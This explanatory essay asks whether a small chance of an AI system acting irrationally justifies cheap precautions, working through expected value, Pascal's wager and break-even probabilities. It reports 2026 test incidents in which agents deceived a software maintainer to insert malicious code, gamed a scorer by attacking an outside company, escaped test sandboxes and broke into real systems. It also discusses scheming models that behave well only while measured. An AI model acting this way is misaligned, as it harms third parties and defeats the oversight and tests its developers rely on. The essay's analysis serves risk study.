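# Can a Tiny Chance That an AI Acts Irrationally Justify Precautions?

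## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide which possible failures deserve a safeguard. According to the small-risk argument, a small probability of a large harm can justify a precaution if the burden of taking it is small enough. The argument tends to come up in exchanges like this one. A company is about to let an AI system manage a hospital's records, and a colleague of the system's builder worries that it might one day delete them all. The builder answers that the system would have to be insane to do that, since deleting the records would serve none of the goals the company gave it. The colleague replies that the builder is probably right, but nobody can be sure the system is sane, and a small chance of insanity is reason enough to keep a copy of the records where the system can't reach it.

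An irrational, or "insane", AI is one whose behaviour does not serve the goals its builders gave it or any goal they would recognise as sensible. No one in the debate has to assume that the AI has a mind. Quite different faults can fit this definition, and the next section separates them.

Informally, the argument is that nobody can be certain an AI system will behave sensibly, so the probability that it will behave insanely is above zero. Some things an insane system could do would be very harmful, and some precautions against them impose little burden. When the harm is large enough compared with the burden of the precaution, even a small probability makes the precaution worth taking. So "only an insane AI would do that" is not, by itself, a reason to skip a precaution.

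The main objection is that the argument proves too much. Every imaginable disaster has some tiny probability, so the same reasoning would seem to require precautions against curses and against toasters that start wars. If it does, the objectors say, the reasoning must be flawed, even if nobody can immediately identify the faulty step.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are equally likely tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Credences depend on what a person knows, so a builder who has tested a system for a year and a colleague who has only read about it can reasonably have different ones. But the colleague disputes the builder's right to a credence of exactly zero.

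Expected value is a way of getting from credences to a decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, we multiply the value of an action's outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add up the results. On this theory, a rational person picks the action with the highest total. The encyclopedia calls this total "expected utility" because the values are utilities, numbers for how much a person cares about an outcome, which need not match amounts of money.

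House insurance shows when a small chance of a large loss justifies a precaution. Suppose a family owns a house worth $300,000 and has a credence of 1 in 2,000 that it will burn down this year. The expected loss is $150, but the insurer charges $200 to cover its staff and make a profit. The policy costs $50 more than the expected loss, yet most people would think the family foolish to go without it, because losing the house would hurt the family much more than its price suggests. If they rate the loss as equivalent to $500,000, and the payout would spare them all of that, the expected loss is $250 and the policy is worth buying. If their credence were only 1 in 20,000, as it might be for a stone house next to a fire station, the expected loss would be $25 and the policy would not be worth $200.

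The family didn't have to think a fire was likely. They will probably pay premiums for decades without making a claim, and this wouldn't show that they were wrong to pay. But the calculation doesn't justify insuring against everything. With these figures, the policy is worth its price only if their credence in a fire is above 1 in 2,500, the break-even probability. An advocate of the small-risk argument needs both results, that improbable harms can matter and that some are too improbable to bother with.

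The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are arguably the most difficult challenge for the builder and the colleague, because nobody has records for a new kind of AI system comparable to insurers' long records of house fires.

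### AI agents and training by reward

The argument matters most for AI agents. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. A program that only answers questions does harm mainly through the people who act on its answers. But an agent with access to a hospital's computers can delete files or send messages directly, so a single fault can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

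Developers usually train an agent rather than write out its behaviour rule by rule, often using reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the agent's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers choose the scoring procedure, but they don't directly choose what the agent will do in situations that never came up during training, and they have to infer most of that from tests.

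The builder's answer still has considerable merit. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) quotes a rough definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. A system that is very intelligent in this sense will seldom defeat its own goals, so a builder who knows the goals can rule out a lot of behaviour. But he knows them only from the training and the tests. A mistake in the scoring, a bug, or a situation unlike anything in training could make his prediction fail, so he should be no more confident in the prediction than he is that none of these has happened.

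### From Pascal's wager to AI

The idea that a person can have good reason to act on something improbable is much older than AI. The best-known early example is Pascal's wager, from the *Pensées* (1670) of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that betting on God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the argument, which are mixed together in his notes.

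He starts by supposing that the bet is free: a believer who turns out to be wrong has lost nothing, and a believer who turns out to be right has gained everything. He then has an imaginary opponent protest that "I may perhaps wager too much", since a religious life has its costs. So Pascal turns to the odds. At an even chance, he says, a gambler should stake one life to win three, and eternal life is worth far more than three. In the last and most famous version he gives up the even chance as well. He treats the reward as infinite, and it then makes no difference what the odds are. If *p* is a person's credence that God exists, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite values for the other outcomes, the calculation in modern notation is:

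- Wagering for God: ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞
- Wagering against God: *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite

The answer is the same for any credence *p* above zero, whether it is one in two or one in a trillion. Critics have attacked nearly every part of this argument. Some doubt that infinite value makes sense, and others point out that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the belief that Pascal recommends.

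The small-risk argument keeps Pascal's idea that an unlikely outcome can settle a decision, but drops the infinite stake. With a finite stake, the size of the probability matters, and a low enough probability makes the precaution a waste of money, as it did for the stone house. The opponent's protest also becomes serious, because a finite benefit can be worth less than the precaution costs.

Finite stakes can still cause trouble if they are large enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also titled *Pascal’s mugging*, imagined a stranger whose threat or promise is finite but so large that expected value favours paying him, however little one believes him. Both presented this as a puzzle, not as advice. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated this way might let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes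 override everything else, whereas a person would dismiss the stranger.

The philosopher Derek Leben applied Pascal's wager to the creation of AI in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). He begins with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. In 2008, when European physicists were about to switch it on, the chemist Otto Rössler sued, arguing that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben notes that most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none declared it utterly impossible. To avoid taking every such worry seriously, he adds a threshold to Pascal's reasoning, so that a risk counts only if it is plausible. He thinks the black hole may fall short of this threshold, while an AI catastrophe could pass it. His argument has three premises: a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity by AI would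 be an infinite loss, and that destruction is plausible. If all three hold, the risks of creating general AI outweigh any good it could do.

Leben finds the premises credible but argues that humanity might also die out because it has no superintelligent AI to save it from some other threat. If that is plausible too, there is a possible infinite loss whether or not we create AI. Leben takes the two losses to cancel, so that the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter in its favour. This step looks doubtful, because the arithmetic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for the wager has rules for adding a finite number to infinity and for multiplying infinity by a positive number, but none for subtracting one infinity from another. If the losses were finite, we would have to ask which catastrophe is more probable and how much creating AI changes the chance of each. Leben's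 wager also concerns a far bigger decision than the one at the hospital. Giving up general AI could be a huge loss, while the colleague only wants a spare copy of some records.

### Is the probability small?

The small-risk argument has no single author. Parts of it appear in the literature on Pascal, in safety engineering and in online debates about AI, and people can easily think of it on their own. It doesn't depend on believing that an AI disaster is likely, so a person who thinks talk of machines destroying humanity is overblown can still want the backup.

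Many people who worry about AI dislike the small-probability framing because they think the probability is high. Häggström says in a footnote that he is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", since readers tend to hear "very small", and that he does not make arguments like Pascal's. His own credence in an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years is around the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2020. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports the answers its writer got from asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer's own guess is about 1%, partly because people who conclude that extinction is near tend to take jobs trying to prevent it. For the same reason, the survey is better evidence of what AI safety workers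 believe than of how large the risk is.

Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with Pascal in a 2009 post. As summarized in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, his point is that the size of the payoff was not the flaw in the wager, and that a large payoff does not make its own probability small. One reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thought that this sort of reply misses the critics' target. The reader wrote that critics doubt there will be a future with septillions of people, which some advocates include in their calculations, and that a high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely. This seems right about arguments that count those future people, but the small-risk argument doesn't need them, because the patients whose records might disappear are alive now.

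The 10% figures are also for a different risk from the one in the colleague's question. They cover catastrophe from AI in general, by any route, including systems that pursue bad goals very competently. Somebody could accept 10% for that and still put the chance that this particular system will wipe the hospital's records at 1 in 10,000.

Risks of that size are familiar from ordinary safety work. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 flight hours. Fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines still use planes that can land with one engine out, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Lewis also estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, and people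 don't think it silly to look. He suggests, as a conservative line, that a risk of one in a million or more should not prompt worries about Pascal. His examples are good evidence that sensible people act on small probabilities, but weaker evidence about AI, since airlines can count engine failures and the builder has only his tests and his judgement.

A decision should depend on the probability that one's own action makes a difference, which can be tiny even when the danger is great. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) illustrates this with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to rig the flip so that everyone goes to heaven, in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still absurd because there is almost no chance that the stranger can do what he says. The builder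 is in a much better position. If the chance that the system deletes the records is 1 in 10,000, and a separate copy would save them nine times out of ten, the chance that the copy makes the difference is 9 in 100,000, nearly as large as the risk itself.

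## What it means for an AI system to act insanely

Suppose the hospital's system does delete all the records. At least four different faults could have caused the deletion, and most of them are not insanity in any strict sense. The builder might still call the system insane, because he had said it would have to be insane to do that.

The deletion may have served no goal at all, in which case it was incoherent behaviour. Partway through a long clean-up job, the system issued a command unrelated to what came before or after it. If the staff restored the records and ran the job again, it might well finish without trouble. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

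Or the system may have competently pursued a goal that nobody meant to give it. Perhaps the scoring procedure rewarded it for reducing errors in the database, and an empty database contains no errors. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI whose utility depends only on the number of paperclips in the universe. With enough power it would turn every atom into paperclips, including those in our bodies. They point out that if it were killing you because of a mathematical error, you could save yourself by showing it the error. But it hasn't made one, so you would have to give it a reason why keeping you alive leads to more paperclips.

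A reversed objective would look even stranger. The company wanted the scoring procedure to subtract a point for every lost record, but a programmer's mistake made it add one. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally trained a language model with this kind of error, called a sign flip. A sign flip could be classed as an unintended goal, but training then makes the system better at what the company most wanted to prevent, whereas a badly chosen goal usually overlaps with the right one to some extent.

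The last possibility is that the system applied its decision rule correctly. In a version of Pascal's mugging, someone threatens to kill a quadrillion people, far more than have ever lived, unless the system deletes the hospital's records. The system gives the threat a probability of one in a trillion, which works out to 1,000 expected deaths. Deleting the records might cause ten deaths, so a system that minimises expected deaths will delete them.

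Miller and colleagues use a strict definition from economics, in which a rational agent is one that maximises its utility. By that standard, only the incoherent system is clearly irrational. The system that emptied the database and the system with the reversed objective both did what best served the goals that training had given them. They look mad because we assume they have the goals the company intended.

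The threatened system is harder to classify. If maximising expected value is the right rule, the system behaved rationally, however odd the result. Someone who thinks a sane agent ignores such threats will call it irrational, but they object to the rule, since the system's arithmetic is correct. The strict definition is too narrow for a builder choosing precautions, because the patients' records are gone in all four cases.

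### "It would gain nothing by doing that"

The builder is probably confident because they think the system would gain nothing by deleting the records. This argument from incentives assumes that the system has a certain goal, that deleting the records would not advance that goal, and that the system does only what advances it.

When all of that is true, the argument is good. We rely on it with people all the time. For example, we don't expect a shopkeeper to burn his own stock. The argument can also make some threats harmless. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that threatens to punish a woman, Alice, unless she treats it well. Once Alice has refused, carrying out the punishment would use up resources and gain the AI nothing. Alice can see this in advance, so she ignores the threat. People use the same reasoning against Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes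 those who did not help create it.

Each of the four faults breaks a step in the argument. If the system has an unintended goal or a reversed objective, the builder is wrong about its goal, and the deletion does serve the goal it actually has. The threatened system has the goal he thinks it has, but it considered a remote possibility that he left out. Alice's reasoning might fail even for a rational AI with a known goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that such an AI could visibly change its own utility function so that breaking its word would lower its utility, which would make its threats credible. It might also carry out a threat for the sake of its reputation if it expected to deal with people like Alice again.

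Incoherent behaviour is a more basic problem because what the system does no longer depends on what it would gain. Showing that the deletion is pointless doesn't make it less likely. Threatening to shut the system down if it deletes anything wouldn't help either, since a penalty deters only an agent whose behaviour responds to it. Saying "it would have to be insane" therefore can't reassure the colleague, who is worried that the system might act insanely.

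Incoherence does make harm that takes many steps less likely, though. Suppose an agent is so erratic that it has only a 50% chance of taking each next step of a harmful plan. It would complete a twenty-step plan about once in a million attempts. But wiping the records may take a single step. An incoherent system is therefore much more likely to cause an accident than to carry out a long conspiracy, and a spare copy of the records protects against such accidents.

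### AI systems moved by tiny probabilities

The threatened hospital system is an example of what worried Yudkowsky in 2007. A system needn't be gullible to behave this way. In the short story that opens their paper, Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that has given up its exclusive interest in paperclips so that people will trust it. It later realises that its earlier self might have hidden a mechanism to bring the old goal back and planted false memories to conceal this, so it spends considerable computing power looking for the mechanism. It also briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the odds are too low to justify that. The search seems prudent and self-destruction seems excessive, but the AI uses the same kind of calculation to decide on both, so a large enough stake would justify self-destruction at the same odds.

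A correct calculation can end badly even when the probabilities aren't small. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) supposes that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million new beings ten times happier. That is 100,000 times as much happiness, so replacing humanity would count as a great improvement for a system that maximised happiness. Barrington doesn't think we should trust such a conclusion. If an AI sets out to kill millions of people, he argues, it could have correctly worked out that this is for the best, but it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with the AI.

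His remedy is to train AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. A hospital system with a constraint against destroying records would refuse the threatening message without having to estimate how likely the threat is. But if the message asked for money instead, and paying broke no constraint, the same calculation would still lead the system to pay. Constraints also protect less against incoherent behaviour, because a system that loses track of its task can presumably lose track of its constraints too.

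Absolute constraints need some way of handling small risks. A system that refused every act with any chance of killing someone couldn't drive to the supermarket. Barrington proposes that the system multiply the seriousness of a violation by its probability and round the result, which would be zero for an ordinary drive. He rounds the product rather than the probability because a small risk of killing a billion people should still count for more than the same risk of killing one.

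This breaks the sure-thing principle, a standard axiom of decision theory. According to this principle, if you should do something when you know a certain fact is true, and also when you know it is false, then you should do it when you don't know. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at a woman, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If the first chamber is loaded, firing would kill her, but many other people will die unless he fires. If any other chamber is loaded, firing would only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie shouldn't fire in the first case, because of his duty, or in the second, because frightening her does no good. But if he doesn't know which case he is in, and a 1% risk is small enough to round to zero, he should fire, since a 1% chance of saving many people outweighs a fright.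 Barrington argues that a system like this wouldn't behave irrationally in any way that matters, and if he is right, a system that breaks the axiom can still be safer than one that follows it.

### Measuring incoherence

Whether real AI systems fail incoherently or by consistently seeking the wrong thing is partly an empirical question. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure it, in research that they did mostly in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

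Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains when the runs are averaged. Variance measures how much the runs differ. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have no consistent direction.

In an invented example, the hospital asks its system to tidy a folder ten times, restoring the records after each run. A run scores 1 if the system leaves the records alone and 0 if it deletes them. A system that deletes them twice has an average score of 0.8. Its bias is 0.2, the distance from that average to the perfect score of 1, and its squared bias is 0.04. Eight of its scores lie 0.2 from the average and two lie 0.8 from it, so the variance is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, 0.20, and the incoherence is the variance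 divided by the error, 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8.

| Deletions in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The system that deletes the records most often is the least incoherent, because on a single yes-or-no task like this one, incoherence equals the success rate. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio of variance to error is *p*. Over several tasks, incoherence can differ from the success rate. Suppose one system always fails the same task out of five, while another fails each of the five tasks one time in five. They make equally many errors, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.8.

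The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models at the time, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software tasks, they used the same calculation as in the hospital example, based on which automated tests each fix passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula that compares probabilities.

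Their most consistent finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longest or took the most actions. In one case, chosen because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected and switched between two answers almost every time.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, separating those in which the model reasoned for longer than its median from those in which it reasoned for less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer runs were considerably more incoherent. By contrast, telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

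The effect of model size was less clear and depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. The Gemma3 and Llama3 families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama3's errors didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

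Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable settings, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. With so few judges and no objective scale, the survey is weak evidence about anything except how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent".

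Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models whose developers specify the training objective badly, and expect the resulting bias to dominate as those models become more capable. But their experiments used tasks with clear right answers, for which they think the models' training objectives were not seriously wrong. So the results are weak evidence of how often the hospital would face an unintended goal or a sign flip.

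They do suggest why testing may miss an incoherent failure. A system that always deletes the records will be caught in the first test. One that deletes them in one run out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred tests. The researchers found that averaging ten answers reduces variance by a factor of ten, but they note that this is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world and can't undo its actions.

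### What the critics say

The paper quickly drew a fairly hostile response online. A writer using the name RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" suggests a confused mind, when the researchers had measured only the share of error that comes from variance. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which would hardly ever make a mistake but would have an incoherence of almost 1. He saw no reason to find that score comforting. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could also score as incoherent.

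RobertM thought the results on size were mixed at best, and that the paper overemphasized the ones that supported its argument. He also complained that the paper doesn't account for a scheming AI, one that behaves well while people are measuring it and pursues its own goal later.

In the discussion below RobertM's post, one of the paper's researchers accepted part of this, writing that the word "coherence" had misled people and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The team then revised its blog post about the paper. In another reply, the team defended the main result, arguing that the effect of length was extremely robust and that a successful schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. That is true when the scheme succeeds, but the reply doesn't address RobertM's worry that a schemer's few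 errors could look random and friendly in the tests beforehand.

One commenter called the finding about length trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance, but this doesn't follow. In the hospital example, a system that deletes the records eight times out of ten makes more mistakes than one that deletes them twice, yet it is less incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes the better point that, for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short chain can. Longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

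*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the label hides several causes. A model may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it could have found by asking one question, or understand the situation but weigh it wrongly. The post proposes repeating the relevant warning just before the risky step to see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the model had the right goal and lost track of it. The post predicts that this explains most of the effect of length, though it reports no experiment. If the hospital faced this kind of failure, a well-timed reminder could be as valuable a precaution as a spare copy, and perhaps cheaper.

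### What happened in the summer of 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence about badly behaved agents comes from cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a routine test in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI counted 19 actions against real targets outside the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

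In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using false identities to win over its maintainer, who refused. AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*.

The agent's behaviour looks coherent. It kept working towards one end, and it edited its earlier messages when somebody challenged it publicly. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), is that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI had set the task, but the testers wanted it finished within limits, so the nearest of the four faults is an unintended goal of finishing the task by any means. AISI isn't sure how far the agent believed the situation was real.

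Researchers know more about an incident earlier in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to attempt a set of security exercises separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every exercise, and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept the cheats.

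METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked an outside company to understand how the scorer worked. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report by the company noze, puts the number of agents in the attack at 700. It also mentions that 7% of the transcripts examined were fake, which is a reason for some caution about motives inferred from transcripts.

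An argument from incentives can fail because it assumes the wrong goal. Before July, a builder could have said that an agent taking a test would gain nothing by attacking Hugging Face. That would have been right if the agent's goal was to solve the exercises honestly. But if training had made the agents seek a high score, the attack made sense because information about the scorer was useful. According to the online version of the report, one agent refused to join in, so even agents in the same test didn't all behave alike.

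These incidents are better evidence for the exception to the industrial-accident prediction, the case of a badly specified objective, than against the prediction itself, although the agents were coherent enough to cooperate for days. They are also a skewed sample, because a coordinated attack on a well-known company sets off alarms and leads to an investigation, while an agent that loses track of its task and spoils a file probably leads to a complaint and a second attempt. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an agent's objective was reversed or that an agent gave in to an implausible threat.

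The rate in this test, 10 runs out of 122 or about 8%, is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI agent will misbehave. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that the institute warned that the public doesn't normally get the models in this form. The task was also to break into things, which no hospital would ask its records system to do. The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind.

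Another count from the same summer shows how much the conditions matter. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the open internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. That is about one in 47,000, against one in 12 at AISI. Anthropic had meant its test environment to be sealed, and a model could get out only where someone had set it up wrongly, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were generally thousands of times safer.

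The three models in Anthropic's incidents also behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that it would be making a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Mythos 5's behaviour fits none of the four faults neatly, because its actions made sense given its false belief but it went wrong in forming that belief.

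Using any of these figures to estimate the chance of mass deaths would be even harder. AISI counted attempts, and the most serious ones failed, in one case because a single person read some code and said no. We would also need to know how often such attempts succeed, how many would have to succeed in a row, and how much harm would follow if they did.

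## The argument premise by premise

How often a harmful attempt succeeds and how much damage follows are two of the quantities on which the small-risk argument depends. It also depends on what the precaution achieves and what it costs. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Nobody can rule out the harmful behaviour, so the probability *p* that it does the harm, if nobody takes the precaution, is above zero.
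2. The harm, *H*, would be very large.
3. The precaution would remove a fraction *f* of the probability, lowering it from *p* to *p*(1 − *f*).
4. The cost of the precaution, *C*, is small.
5. The precaution creates no new danger of comparable size.
6. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.

The conclusion is that they should take the precaution.

The first five premises are mostly empirical. Evidence about the AI system, the hospital and the backup could support or undermine any of them, although putting a price on deaths also requires a value judgement. Testing cannot settle the premise about expected value, because it is a claim about how to make decisions. Some philosophers prefer other rules when probabilities are very small.

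Someone could accept all six premises as worded and still refuse to pay for a copy of the records, because "above zero", "very large" and "small" don't establish whether the benefit is bigger than the cost. If the colleague says only that nobody can be certain, he has shown that *p* isn't zero, but he still has to show that it is high enough to justify the cost.

### The break-even probability

Without the precaution, the hospital's expected loss is *p* × *H*. With it, the hospital pays *C* for certain and still has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *f*) × *H*. The expected gain from the precaution is the difference:

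*pH* − [*p*(1 − *f*)*H* + *C*] = *pfH* − *C*

So the hospital should act if *p* × *f* × *H* exceeds *C*. Dividing both sides by *f* × *H* gives the break-even probability:

Break-even probability = *C* ÷ (*f* × *H*)

In the house insurance example, *f* is 1 because the payout covers the whole loss. Dividing $200 by $500,000 gives 1 in 2,500.

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the probability of a disaster costing $10 billion. The break-even probability is $1 million ÷ $5 billion, or 2 in 10,000. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm, five times its cost. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, it prevents only $50,000, far less than its cost. The table shows how the answer changes with the other numbers.

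| Cost *C* | Fraction removed *f* | Harm *H* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | $10 billion | 2 in 10,000 |
| $1 million | 0.5 | $10 trillion | 2 in 10 million |
| $1 million | 0.05 | $10 billion | 2 in 1,000 |
| $100 | 0.5 | $10 billion | 2 in 100 million |

Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million. At that price, $10 billion corresponds to about 850 deaths and $10 trillion to about 850,000.

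If nothing limits *H*, any probability above zero can justify a precaution. At a probability of one in a trillion, a harm of more than $2 quintillion would justify spending $1 million on the same safeguard. Someone who can keep claiming a larger harm can therefore always win the argument, unless the probability falls at least as fast as the claimed harm grows. The stranger in Pascal's mugging relies on this, but the colleague at the hospital can't keep raising the claimed harm because the hospital has a limited number of patients.

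If *C* is zero, the break-even probability is zero too, so any *p* above zero is enough to justify a precaution that does some good. Pascal's wager also starts by supposing that the bet is free. Free precautions are rare, though, and even cheap ones add up, since 10,000 precautions at $100 each cost $1 million.

Companies already use a version of this rule to set security budgets. In *Security ROI*, Schneier (2008) imagines a company that estimates it would lose $20 million if an embarrassing security failure got into the newspapers, and puts the odds at 1 in 10,000 a year. Under the rule, it can spend up to $2,000 a year to remove the risk entirely, or $1,000 to halve it. But the finance chief thinks the loss would be only $10 million, which halves the budget. Then a salesman finds a web page that gives the odds as 1 in 1,000, and a product costing ten times as much looks like a good investment.

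Schneier's example is a fair warning about guessed inputs, but the hospital only needs to know whether *p* is above the break-even probability, not its exact value. If the builder thinks the chance of deletion is 1 in 10,000 and the colleague thinks it is 1 in 100, they can buy the copy without settling their disagreement when the break-even probability is 1 in a million, because both estimates are above it. They have to settle it when the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000, which falls between their estimates.

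### Huw Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this because it lacks a catchy slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he offers his title as one. If the cost and effectiveness of the precaution are held fixed, his general principle follows from the break-even formula. In the table, a harm a thousand times larger makes the break-even probability a thousand times smaller.

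Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI does today. He points out that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concern, and that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as certain as they needed to be to dismiss such a large harm. He compares the case with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people. Engineers at the company that supplied seals for its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

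NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

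Price also claims that whoever wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk bears the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it does far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. He thinks anyone who calls this unfair hasn't understood risk management. He takes his examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

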